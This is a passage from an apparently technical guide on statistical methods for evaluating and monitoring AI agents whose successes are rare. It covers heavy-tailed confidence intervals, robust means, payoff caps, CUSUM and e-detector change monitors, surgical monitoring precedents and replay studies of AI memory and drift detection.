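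Two papers from late 2026 work out how much an analyst has to assume. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, define an *effective sample size*, which is the number of attempts n multiplied by a share α between 0 and 1. Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from payoffs common enough to show up in the sample. Formally, it is the largest γ for which payoffs with

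(distance from the mean in standard deviations)² ≤ nγ / log(1/δ)

supply at least a share γ of the variance. Here δ is the permitted error rate, so log(1/δ) is about 3 for a 95% interval.

Failures supply 2% of B's variance, and wins supply the rest. A win lies 7 standard deviations above the mean, so wins count only once n/3 reaches 7², or 49, at about 147 attempts. Until then α is 0.02, so 100 attempts have an effective size of 2. C's jackpot doesn't count until about 2,900 attempts, so 1,000 attempts have an effective size of only 42.

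The shortest interval that is valid for all distributions with at least a given α has a width proportional to 1/√(nα). Hammouda and colleagues prove that no method can learn α from the data and shorten the interval accordingly, so the analyst has to supply a lower limit for α. In their simulations, with that limit set at 0.25, their intervals kept the stated coverage even when the true α was 0.1, while ordinary intervals fell short. The result at 0.1 is encouraging, but their theorem doesn't guarantee coverage when α is below the limit, and coverage could fail for a less favorable distribution.

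Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, study the same ambiguity in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A run of small payoffs may come from a poor option or from an excellent one whose large payoffs haven't appeared yet. Their *visibility* condition limits how much value can hide in rare events:

hidden mean ≤ a × √(p × v)

The left side is the part of the mean that would disappear if a set of payoffs with total probability p never occurred. On the right, v measures the spread of the remaining payoffs, and a is a constant chosen in advance. The condition must hold for every such set with probability up to some limit q. If it does, the learner can use the spread it already sees to roughly estimate how much of the mean it might be missing.

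B violates this condition once q reaches 2%. Leaving out its wins removes 0.02 × 98 = 1.96 from the mean, and the remaining payoffs are all zero, so v and the right side of the condition are also zero. To allow for an option like B, the learner has to set q below 2% and accept more exploration. By Do and Nguyen's lower bound, a learner making 10,000 choices would have to allow roughly 460 attempts on an option that has never paid anything. The proven upper limit for their own algorithm is about 23,000 attempts in this case, which is more than the whole run, so the theory is more useful for identifying the necessary assumptions than for budgeting attempts.

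### Averages that ignore extreme values

*Robust* estimates of a mean limit the influence of extreme observations. They work well when the extremes are recording errors, or when the analyst mainly wants a stable estimate. For an agent like B, they limit the influence of the wins, because the wins are the extreme observations.

The *truncated mean* replaces any payoff above a cut-off with zero and then averages as usual. Feng, Parada and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry*, use a version whose cut-off rises as data accumulate. When the payoffs have a known limit v on their variance, the cut-off for the s-th attempt is

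√(v × s / L)

where L is a logarithm that sets the level of confidence. Take v = 196, B's true variance, and L = 3, which corresponds to 95%. The cut-off doesn't reach 100 until attempt 153, so every earlier win counts as zero. After 300 attempts the estimate is about 1 on average, half the true mean, and after 1,000 it is still only 1.7. The theory allows for this with a wide margin of error. The estimate misleads when someone reports it without that margin.

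The *median-of-means* splits the attempts into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one freak result can distort only one block. But with 20 attempts per block, about two thirds of B's blocks contain no win (0.98^20 = 67%), so the median is usually zero. Adding more blocks of the same size makes a zero median more likely. Over 2,000 attempts, B earns about 4,000 on average, but the median of its 100 block averages is zero more than 99.9% of the time.

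Each block needs at least 35 attempts before most blocks are likely to contain a win. The usual theory fixes the number of blocks, so they get longer as data accumulate. Hammouda and colleagues used a formula that gives 29 blocks for a 95% interval, so B would need about 1,000 attempts to fill blocks of that size.

Another robust estimate, from Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, shrinks large payoffs smoothly:

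(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × payoff)), with λ negative

They tested the estimator with λ = −0.1 on a heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 1, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. With ten observations, its variance was 0.10, compared with 1.54 for the ordinary average. Its estimates were also about 0.16 too low on average, and still 0.16 too low with 10,000 observations. Its mean squared error was nevertheless smaller than the ordinary average's at every sample size they tried, so for this distribution the lower variance outweighed the bias.

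With the same λ and unlimited data, the formula gives 1 for policy A and 0.2 for policy B, so the worse policy gets a score five times as high. Setting λ to −0.001 would raise B's value to 1.9. But choosing λ well requires knowing roughly how large the wins can be, and an operator who knows that can use the information more directly.

### Frequency, size and a cap

The mean payoff is the success rate multiplied by the average size of a win, and the operator can examine the two separately. Every attempt gives information about the success rate, so the methods for failure streaks apply unchanged, but only wins give information about size. If B's reference period has 4 successes in 200 attempts, the operator has 200 observations of frequency and only 4 of size.

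Measuring win frequency and win size separately also shows what has changed. An agent that wins as often as before but earns less per win has a different problem from one that has stopped winning. A fall in frequency isn't always bad. If an update halves B's success rate to 1% but makes each win worth 300, its mean rises from 2 to 3, although a test of frequency alone would eventually raise an alarm. The operator should check the sizes of recent wins before undoing such an update.

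To put an upper limit on the mean, the operator also needs a cap on the payoff. If no attempt can pay more than M, a policy with mean m must pay something on at least m/M of its attempts. The chance of n straight failures is therefore at most (1 − m/M)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of failures needed to conclude that a policy's mean is below A's mean of 1:

| Largest possible payoff | Straight failures needed |
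|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 |
| No limit | No number is enough |

Romano and Wolf point out that ordinary bell-curve and bootstrap intervals have a worst-case coverage of zero even when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because a rare payoff can be missing from the whole sample. They construct an interval that is valid at every sample size for payoffs in a known range, and prove that it becomes about as short as the ordinary ones in large samples.

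Some payoffs already have a cap, such as a score that can't exceed 100 or a contract with a maximum fee, and applying that cap leaves the mean unchanged. Otherwise the operator can choose a cap and count any larger win as equal to it, but this estimates the capped mean rather than the actual one. A cap of 100 cuts C's mean nearly in half, from 2 to 1.05, and reduces the number of attempts needed under Cochran's rule from 22,000 to about 1,400. The operator should declare the cap before seeing the results, since a cap chosen afterwards can put either policy ahead.

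It also helps to report how much of the total came from the largest win. Suppose C earns 2,000 over 1,000 attempts, with 950 from 19 ordinary wins and 1,050 from one jackpot. Without the jackpot, its average would drop from 2 to 0.95 and A would look better. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that the comparison depends on a single result.

A small share is less informative. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts of C contain no jackpot. In that case, the largest win makes up only about 5% of the total, so the payoffs look evenly spread even though the measured average is far too low.

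### When one lucky win looks like skill

The opposite mistake is to see a large win and conclude that a poor policy is good. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 with probability 1%. The slot machine averages only $0.50 per play, but anyone who sees it pay out early will overrate it. The chance of at least one payout in 30 plays is 26%, and a single payout brings the observed average to at least $1.67 per play.

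If a team tries 20 policies 30 times each, and all of them are as bad as the slot machine, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will seem to beat the certain dollar. A team that picks the best performer from many short trials is therefore likely to pick a policy that was just lucky.

Training can make the same mistake automatically. The *policy gradient* method makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and less likely if it earned less. Osband studies variants that pay more attention to surprising successes. They score each attempt by its *delight*:

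delight = advantage × surprisal

The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward, and the surprisal is the negative log of the policy's probability of choosing that action. One variant weights every attempt by its delight. Another, the "Kondo gate", saves computation by learning only from attempts with enough delight.

This is useful when a rare success reveals something worth learning, but it backfires on the slot machine. Suppose the policy already plays the machine only 1% of the time. A payout has an advantage of about 49 and a surprisal of 4.6, so its delight is about 226. A losing play has a delight of about −4.6. The gate keeps the payout and discards the losses, even though the losses show that the machine is a bad choice.

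Osband calls this the *gambling pathology* and proves a proposition about when it occurs, using a choice between two actions. One action gives a fixed reward. The other gives a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ and a mean that is lower by Δ.

- If σ is much smaller than Δ, the worse action almost never appears to beat expectations.
- If σ is much larger than Δ, it often does. When σ is ten times Δ, this happens on about 46% of tries.
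- The false signal grows as the policy improves. Each time the policy makes the worse action ten times rarer, the surprisal rises by 2.3.

The slot machine has the same ratio of σ to Δ, about 10, but it doesn't fit the bell-curve model well. It beats expectations on only 1% of plays, rather than 46%, so its false signals are much rarer and much larger than the proposition implies.

Osband tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A small neural network guessed the digit and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Osband made guessing "0" a gamble by adding random noise with a mean of zero to the reward for that guess. With little noise, weighting by delight learned better than the ordinary policy gradient. Once the standard deviation of the noise reached about 1, delight weighting collapsed, while the ordinary method got worse gradually. When all ten guesses had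 equally noisy rewards, the two methods got worse together, so the collapse came from having noise on only one action.

This supports the proposition but is limited evidence about agents with rare large wins, because the noise was as likely to lower the reward as to raise it and affected every guess of "0" rather than one in a hundred. The experiment also tested the weighting variant, not the gate.

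No calculation using only a single attempt's reward and the probability of its action can distinguish a real discovery from a lucky draw, because both can produce the same numbers. Osband proposes repeating trials or learning a model of the rewards.

Suppose a new policy wins $50 on its first attempt, and the operator wonders whether its success rate is 5%, worth $2.50 per attempt, or 1%, like the slot machine. The win is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each later failure multiplies that 5-to-1 ratio by 0.95/0.99, so 39 straight failures bring it back to about 1, and the operator knows no more about which rate is right than before the win.

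## Monitoring for a change while the agent stays in use

A single test, even one that allows repeated looks at the data, checks whether the agent has been working since the first attempt. An operator who runs an agent for months needs to detect a later change, because the agent may work normally for thousands of attempts and then break at an unpredictable time.

Suppose the operator leaves an e-process running, such as the bet that the success rate has fallen to 0.2%. After 1,000 attempts by a healthy agent, with the expected 20 successes, the stake has shrunk from 1 to less than a trillionth. If the agent then stops succeeding, the bet must first recover those losses, so the stake takes about 1,700 straight failures to reach 20, compared with 165 if the agent had been broken from the start.

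A monitor avoids this by discarding old evidence, so that it can quickly detect a change that began recently. But because it in effect starts over every few attempts, ordinary bad luck will eventually make a working agent set off the alarm. The probability of a false alarm, which was the natural measure for a single test, is close to 100% for any such monitor that runs long enough. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) describes the two measures that statisticians use instead. The *average run length* is the mean number of attempts before a working agent sets off the alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of attempts between a real change and the alarm, usually averaged over the possible outcomes after the change, assuming the history before it that makes the delay longest.

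A monitor can limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, do this by placing smaller and smaller bets on later starting points. Their monitor takes longer to detect later changes, though the delay grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. It may also miss a change altogether.

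### An alarm after L straight failures

The simplest monitor sounds an alarm whenever the agent fails L times in a row, and starts counting again after every success. To find its average run length, let E_L be the mean number of attempts before a working agent first fails L times in a row. The agent must first fail L − 1 times in a row, which takes E_(L−1) attempts on average, and then make one more attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt also fails and the alarm sounds. With probability p it succeeds and the count returns to zero:

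E_L = E_(L−1) + 1 + p × E_L

Solving for E_L gives (E_(L−1) + 1)/(1 − p). Applying this L times, starting from E_0 = 0, gives

average run length = ((1 − p)^(−L) − 1) / p

An alarm set to go off after 149 straight failures has an average run length of 965 attempts for the 2% agent, meaning it will go off after 965 attempts on average even if the agent's success rate hasn't changed. The chance of 149 straight failures from a starting point chosen in advance is only 4.9%, but an operator who runs 50 attempts a day and treats every such streak as significant will get a false alarm about every 19 days. To get only one false alarm per 10,000 attempts, or 200 days, the operator has to wait for 263 straight failures.

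These are averages, and false alarms arrive irregularly. With the limit at 263, a working agent still has about an 8% chance of setting off the alarm within its first 1,000 attempts.

The longer streak makes the monitor slower. If the agent can no longer succeed at all, the delay is at most 263 attempts instead of 149. The difference is much larger for a partial failure. If the success rate falls to 1%, the same formula with p = 0.01 gives an average wait of 347 attempts with the limit at 149, and about 1,300 with the limit at 263. The waits are this long because each success resets the count to zero, and an agent with a 1% success rate still succeeds about once every 100 attempts.

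### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, lets a success count against the evidence without wiping it out. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The operator names a working rate and a suspected rate, here 2% and 1%, and keeps a running score of the log-likelihood ratio:

- each failure adds ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.010
- each success subtracts ln 2, or about 0.693
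- if the score would fall below zero, it stays at zero

One success therefore cancels about 68 failures. If the score starts at zero and the agent fails 100 times, the score rises to 1.02. A success then lowers it to 0.32, and an immediate second success lowers it to zero rather than −0.37. Because the score never goes below zero, successes in a good month can't offset failures caused by a later fault.

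The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. For an average run length of 10,000 attempts, an exact calculation gives a threshold of about 3.55. Starting from zero, the score reaches this threshold after 350 failures in a row, or after more failures if some successes come between them.

The streak alarm is also a CUSUM, one in which the suspected success rate is zero. A single success rules out that rate, so the score returns to zero however high it was. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any counter is a CUSUM for some particular change if it adds and subtracts fixed amounts, can't go below zero and drifts down while nothing is wrong. This holds whether or not its designer had such a change in mind.

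The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratios but treats the unknown starting point differently. CUSUM keeps the ratio for the most suspicious starting point, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the ratios for all of them. Its score starts at zero, and each new attempt changes it by the rule

new score = (old score + 1) × multiplier

The multiplier is 0.99/0.98 for a failure and 0.5 for a success. The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with this attempt.

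While the agent is working properly, its Shiryaev–Roberts score grows by exactly 1 per attempt on average, so the average run length equals the average score at the moment of the alarm. A failure raises a high score by only about 1%, so the score can't go far past the threshold. A threshold of 10,000 therefore gives an average run length between 10,000 and about 10,100 attempts, which the operator can work out without a simulation.

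Each of the three monitors below gives about one false alarm per 10,000 attempts. The delays are averages that assume the score is at zero when the change happens.

| Monitor | Rate falls from 2% to 1% | Falls to 0.5% | Falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 straight failures | 1,310 | 550 | 263 |
| CUSUM for a fall to 1% | 900 | 510 | 350 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts for a fall to 1% | 1,000 | 620 | 456 |

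Shin and colleagues cite proofs that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its run length when the operator has specified both rates correctly. In the table, each CUSUM is the fastest at detecting the change it was designed for, including the streak alarm for total failure. An operator who mainly fears crashed tools and broken graders should count consecutive failures. One who worries more about a model update making the agent somewhat worse should use the CUSUM for a fall to 1%, which takes 87 more attempts to detect a total failure but about 400 fewer to detect a halved rate.

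Even so, 900 attempts cost $270,000 at $300 each, and the damaged agent succeeds in nine of them, while a healthy one would have succeeded in 18.

### E-detectors, and what they guarantee

These run lengths assume that each attempt by a working agent has exactly a 2% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. Real agents face easy and hard stretches, and nobody has a full model of how their results depend on one another. Shin and colleagues designed *e-detectors* for this situation.

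An e-detector starts a new betting game, with a stake of 1, at each of the agent's attempts. Each game is an e-process, so a bettor can't expect to profit from it while the agent is working properly. The monitor either adds up the current stakes in all the games, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or takes the largest, as in CUSUM, and sounds an alarm when the result reaches a threshold A.

The guarantee has a short proof. After t attempts there have been t games, each with an expected stake of at most 1, so the expected total is at most t. If the operator stops at a moment that depends on the results, the expected total is still at most the expected number of attempts. The total is at least A when the alarm sounds, so the average number of attempts before a false alarm is also at least A. Saha and Ramdas add that the chance of a false alarm within the first m attempts is at most m/A. If A is 10,000,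 that chance is at most 10% in the first 1,000 attempts.

As with a single e-process, the bets only have to be fair at the lowest success rate a working agent can have, so the operator doesn't need to describe how the rate varies above that floor. With a floor of 1% and a suspected rate of 0.5%, the Shiryaev–Roberts version takes 782 straight failures to reach 10,000, instead of 456.

The CUSUM version is much more cautious than it needs to be here. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) proves that a CUSUM with threshold b has an average run length above e^b, and explains why the true figure is larger by a constant factor, which is about 320 for the 2% agent. An operator who wanted one false alarm per 10,000 attempts and relied on the e^b bound alone would set the threshold at ln 10,000, or 9.2. They would get one false alarm per 3 million attempts, but would need about 2,700 attempts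 to notice that the rate had halved.

E-detectors also work for payoffs that vary in size, provided the payoffs have a cap. Shin and colleagues applied one to eight seasons of winning and losing margins for the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before it improved was −1 or worse. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after star LeBron James returned.

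The guarantee covers false alarms, not detection speed, and it depends on the floor being right. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a case where such a premise failed completely. The study replayed 405 clean data streams, from models that kept adapting during use and monitored themselves, through two e-detectors. Both detectors gave an alarm on every stream at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In one group of 135 runs with the threshold at 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version gave at least 193 alarms in every run. Part of the problem is that the guarantee concerns the first false alarm and doesn't limit how many follow when the monitor restarts. But alarms on every clean stream at every threshold mean that the detectors were responding to the broken premise, which a higher threshold would not have fixed.

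### What rarity costs

In 1971 Gary Lorden found the shortest worst-case delay that any monitor can achieve as its average run length grows very large:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Here D is the average information per attempt, the amount by which the log-likelihood ratio rises per attempt after the change:

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

D is 0.0031 for a fall from 2% to 1% and 0.131 for a fall from 50% to 25%. By this formula, noticing that a success rate has halved therefore takes about 42 times as many attempts at 2% as at 50%. Because of the logarithm in the numerator, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay once they are already rare. Going from one false alarm in 10,000 attempts to one in a million lengthens the delay in the formula by only half.

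However, the formula holds in the limit of very long run lengths, and for rare events it can be far off at the run lengths people use.

| Average run length | 2% to 1%: formula | 2% to 1%: CUSUM | 50% to 25%: formula | 50% to 25%: CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,950 | 900 | 70 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,430 | 2,330 | 106 | 83 |

At 10,000 attempts per false alarm, the formula overstates the delay for the 2% agent more than threefold, and rarity lengthens the delay by a factor of about 18 rather than 42. The formula is off because it ignores a constant factor of 320. A constant factor hardly changes the logarithm of an astronomically large run length, but ln 320 is 5.8, well over half of ln 10,000. The 2% agent succeeds only about 200 times in 10,000 attempts, so there are far fewer separate chances for bad luck to build up to a false alarm than the number of attempts suggests. The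 formula is useful for comparing agents or estimating roughly how much a longer run length adds to the delay, but an operator should calculate or simulate the delay before planning around it.

### Three decades of surgical monitoring

Surgeons have the longest experience of watching for changes in a rare yes-or-no outcome, in their case a death or a serious complication. Steiner (2000) traces the first proposal to use CUSUM for surgical performance to 1992 and the first application to 1994. In that application, de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994) studied one surgeon's cluster of failures in an operation on newborns with transposed main arteries. The surgeon wondered whether the "bad run" was chance or a decline in performance, which is the same question an operator asks after 100 failures.

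De Leval and colleagues found signs of suboptimal performance, which retraining seemed to have corrected. The evidence that retraining helped is weak, since they examined the period because it was bad, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad period even if nobody does anything.

Much of the later debate was about which chart to use. Many hospitals plot a running total of expected minus observed deaths, called a variable life-adjusted display or VLAD. It's easy to read because the line's height shows how many lives were saved or lost relative to expectation. But the line can climb without limit, so a surgeon's good first year can offset poor results in the second. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts in each of four situations, with an average run length of about 1,300 patients, and compared them with published simulations of the VLAD.

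| Situation | Measured at patient | VLAD charts over the limit | CUSUM charts over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths as expected, 5% | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Expected 1%, actual 2% | 25 | 8% | 1% |
| Expected 1%, actual 2% | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Expected 10%, with six deaths in a row at patients 94 to 99 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| Expected 10%, actual 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

CUSUM does better in the situations that matter most, and the row with six consecutive deaths clearly shows the effect of credit. When the rate has doubled, the VLAD leads early because its limits start out narrow, but it would lose that lead if the change came later. The comparison isn't perfectly even because the two charts were not set to the same average run length, but they give false signals at similar rates when deaths are as expected.

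In the same simulations, two thirds of the CUSUM charts were still below the limit after 200 patients, even though the death rate was double the expected 1%. Surgeons watch for a rare event to become more common, so each death is a strong signal. Detecting a change is harder for the operator of the 2% agent, who is watching for a rare event to become rarer and has to notice its absence. By the formula for D, a rise from 2% to 4% gives about 2.5 times as much information per case as a fall from 2% to 1%.

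Small numbers make this worse. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven cases and an expected failure rate of 1.25%. The hospital has a 92% chance of seeing no failures, and still an 84% chance if the odds of failure double, so no chart can reliably detect the change from seven cases. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied CUSUM to newborns in poor condition at birth, which happened in 0.44% of deliveries. Over a year the hospital had 27 such births, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled. So a chart can monitor an event rarer than the 2% agent's successes if there are thousands of cases and the change is a rise.

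Hospitals also treat a signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ transplantation in the UK, lists a real deterioration, a bad run and pure chance as possible causes. The study of newborns recommends checking the recorded data for errors first, much as the operator of an agent should first check the grader. The tolerable number of false signals depends on how much work each one creates. Snyder (2019) describes a French transplant scheme whose designers accepted a false-positive rate of 10% to 40%, and warns that a system with too many signals, many of them false, isn't workable.

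A method for monitoring surgeons is worth copying for agents. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, adjusted for each patient's risk, that were built to detect a doubling or halving of serious complications. When a score crosses the limit, the chart marks the whole period since the score was last zero, and the excess complications in that period are counted. For an agent, the last zero gives a rough date for the start of the trouble, which the operator can compare with the list of changes to the model and its tools. The last success is a worse guide, because an agent that has declined but still sometimes succeeds will have had some successes since the change.

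### Tests on AI systems

Zhou, Rong and colleagues replayed streams of recorded results to test how well AI agents detect that their stored knowledge is no longer correct. Some agents save answers that took several steps of reasoning and reuse them when the same problems come up again. If a fact behind an answer changes, the agent keeps giving the old answer. Two existing systems, ExpeL and ACE, decide whether to rely on such a memory by counting its successes and failures, with equal weight for each.

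Weighting failures and successes equally gives a CUSUM tuned to an extreme change, such as a memory that was right 95% of the time becoming wrong 95% of the time. If an edit leaves that memory wrong only 25% of the time, successes still outnumber failures, so the score drifts towards zero even though the memory is damaged. The correct weights for that change are about 7 for a failure and 1 for a success. With those weights, and an average of about 160,000 uses between false alarms, the monitor detected the change after 41 uses. Equal weights took 5.7 times as many. ExpeL and ACE also let credit build up without limit, as the VLAD does, so they may never detect a partial change.

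In the replay, five language models answered questions that required combining several facts, while edits changed some of those facts. When the streams ended, a likelihood-ratio CUSUM had failed to retire 2% of the 156 memories that had gone stale, compared with about half for counters in the style of ExpeL and ACE. One memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 37% after an edit. The CUSUM raised an alarm on the fourth checked answer after the edit, when the memory had produced 29 stale answers. Under the counters, it was still in use at the end of the stream, after 2,427 stale answers.

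Zhou, Rong and colleagues report that the counters needed about 60 times as many uses to retire a stale memory. That figure understates the gap, because half the memories were still in service when the recording stopped, and the average counts them as retired at that moment. The same problem arises when old logs are replayed to test a monitor. Leaving out the streams that ended before an alarm would understate the delay even more, because it removes the slowest detections.

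The replay is good evidence for weighting results by their likelihood ratio and for not letting the score fall below zero. It is weaker evidence about the delays to expect from an agent that rarely succeeds. Four checked answers were enough in the replay because a healthy memory was almost always right, which made each failure strong evidence of a change. The 2% agent usually fails even when healthy, so a failure is very weak evidence, and one success should weigh as much as 68 failures.

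Another choice is whether to watch the outcome or any kind of change. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI models write programs for tasks such as arcade games and managing servers, then changed the environment while the programs ran unattended. They compared two monitors. A one-line rule raised an alarm when a program's success count in an episode fell below half its normal average, while a general monitor checked the program's records for unusual values.

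| Task | Failures missed: outcome rule | Failures missed: general monitor | Needless alarms: outcome rule | Needless alarms: general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 7% | 5% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 9% | 18% | 0% | 58% |
| Managing servers | 8% | 0% | 0% | 52% |

A needless alarm here is one given when the environment had changed but the program still worked. The checks that the main model had written into its own programs missed 52% to 64% of the failures on these tasks. The outcome rule was clearly the best overall, but it depends on frequent successes. Half the 2% agent's average is 0.01 successes per attempt, so the rule would give an alarm after every failure. It can work for this agent only if the operator adds up results over hundreds of attempts, as CUSUM does.

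General monitors are faster when successes are rare, because every attempt, even a failed one, leaves a record they can use. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built e-detectors for streams of text and images. Before each new item arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed. In one version, a language model writes the guess as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor then bets that the next item will fit the guess better than a set of examples from before the change do.

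With only 30 such examples, the monitors kept to their intended average run length in tests without a change. When the share of reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the version with yes-or-no questions detected the change fastest, only slightly later than a monitor given the answer in advance. The researchers also tested the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital, from 60 days before a known model update to 60 days after it. Monitors that kept updating what they looked for again beat those that looked for the same thing throughout.

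Many of the hospital's doctors thought the update had improved the notes. The alarm correctly signaled a change, but anyone looking for a defect would have considered it a false alarm. Thirty examples also wouldn't be enough to monitor the 2% agent's success rate, because 30 of its attempts contain no success more often than not. An operator can use this kind of monitor to learn early that the agent is behaving differently, but somebody then has to find out whether the difference matters.

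*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) avoided the harmless alarms by betting only on errors. Its monitor follows a question-answering system and raises an alarm when the system misses the right answer more often than a certified limit allows. In replays of stored results with a total false-alarm budget of 5%, it raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases where an audit had judged the change harmful, and in none of the 222 harmless or unchanged cases. The result is strong, but errors were common enough to count, with a target of 10%, and 5,000 questions is a generous allowance for a system that needs few resources per answer.

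### Drifting baselines and gradual change

A CUSUM compares the agent with a fixed base rate that has to be estimated. A reference period with 20 successes in 1,000 attempts gives an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. Suppose the operator sets up the CUSUM to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but the healthy agent's true success rate is 1.5%. The monitor then gives a false alarm about every 2,300 attempts instead of every 10,000. If the healthy rate was 2% and has fallen to 1.5%, the alarm also takes about 2,300 attempts on average. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent succeeds 1.5% of the time in both once monitoring starts.

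Base rates also go out of date. NHS Blood and Transplant compares each heart transplant centre with its own past, and *Updating Baseline Rates Used for Heart CUSUM* describes moving the baseline and the monitoring period forward from time to time. When it was written, the baseline was 2015 to 2018 and monitoring had begun in January 2019. Medicine improves slowly, so a baseline can last for years. But an agent may get a new model every few months, and each new baseline needs 1,000 attempts to include 20 successes.

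Continuously updating the baseline, for example by comparing each block of 1,000 attempts with the block before, can hide a change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that once both blocks come from after the change, there is no difference left to find, so a monitor that keeps no earlier evidence will miss it.

Gradual decline is even harder to detect by comparing neighbouring blocks, because they never differ by much. Suppose the agent's success rate falls by a tenth of its value every 1,000 attempts. After seven steps it has more than halved, from 2% to 0.96%. Detecting a single step from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 attempts on each side, so comparing neighbouring blocks will almost certainly miss the decline. Comparing with a fixed baseline eventually detects it, but also with a delay. The score of the CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 1% tends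 to rise only when the success rate is below 1.44%, which this agent takes about 3,100 attempts to reach.

A workable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed and move it only on a known date for a known reason, such as a new model or a new set of tasks. Before adopting a new baseline, the operator should compare it with both the original and the last one, so that a series of small declines can't pass unnoticed. Dubey and Huo follow a stricter version of this rule, choosing each new configuration before they collect fresh data to set its limits. In one test, they replaced the model with a weaker one. The system missed the right answer 16.4% of the time with limits carried over from the old model, but 9.9% with limits set on fresh data, just under its 10% target.

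Some agents have no stable baseline because they learn from their own experience while in use. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for such agents. An operator could freeze a copy of the agent and run it and the live agent on the same tasks. This separates a change in the agent from a change in the tasks, but it requires twice as many attempts.

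All of these monitors miss short faults. One of the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 lasted only four days. An operator running 50 attempts a day would have made 200 attempts in that time, but even a total failure takes 263 attempts to set off the alarm.

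## Getting more evidence from each attempt

The 2% agent usually fails even when its policy is working, so waiting for more final results is a slow way to detect a problem. It's usually more efficient to learn more from each attempt.

If the operator can still run a trusted earlier version of the agent, they can give it and the current version the same tasks. If the logs record the chance events in each attempt, such as which tool calls failed, the operator can correct the results for luck. If the tasks have known milestones, the operator can count how far each attempt got. Of these three methods, correcting for luck usually helps least when the agent rarely succeeds.

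### Running two versions on the same tasks

The operator runs the suspect version and the trusted version once each on every task, with the same limits and grader. If both succeed or both fail, the pair doesn't favor either version, so the comparison depends on the pairs where the results differ. If the versions are equally good at every task, each of these differences is as likely to favor one version as the other. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be under that assumption.

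*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. An old and a new method both solve seven and both fail on four. Of the remaining nine, the new method solves eight and the old method solves one. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time. Ignoring the pairing and comparing only the totals, 15 out of 20 against 8 out of 20, would give a p-value of 5.4% with Fisher's exact test.

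Pairing helps because it keeps differences in task difficulty, which can be larger than the differences between agents, from affecting the comparison. In *UserSWE* (2026), 11 coding agents attempted the same 72 tasks. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.283 across tasks and 0.073 across agents. If each agent had drawn its own tasks, a weaker agent with easier tasks could have outscored a stronger one.

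On fresh tasks, though, pairing helps little with the 2% agent. If its success rate varies across tasks according to the Beta distribution used earlier (α = 0.1, β = 4.9), two healthy versions given the same 1,000 tasks would both fail about 963 times, both succeed about four times and disagree about 33 times. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference between them by only a sixth. If the suspect can no longer succeed at all, the operator needs five disagreements, all in favor of the trusted version, before the coin-toss probability falls below 5% (0.5^5 = 3%). That takes about 250 tasks, or 500 attempts. With a well-measured base rate, the operator needs only 149 attempts by the suspect. Pairing on fresh tasks is therefore mainly useful when the reference data are poor or the tasks may have become harder.

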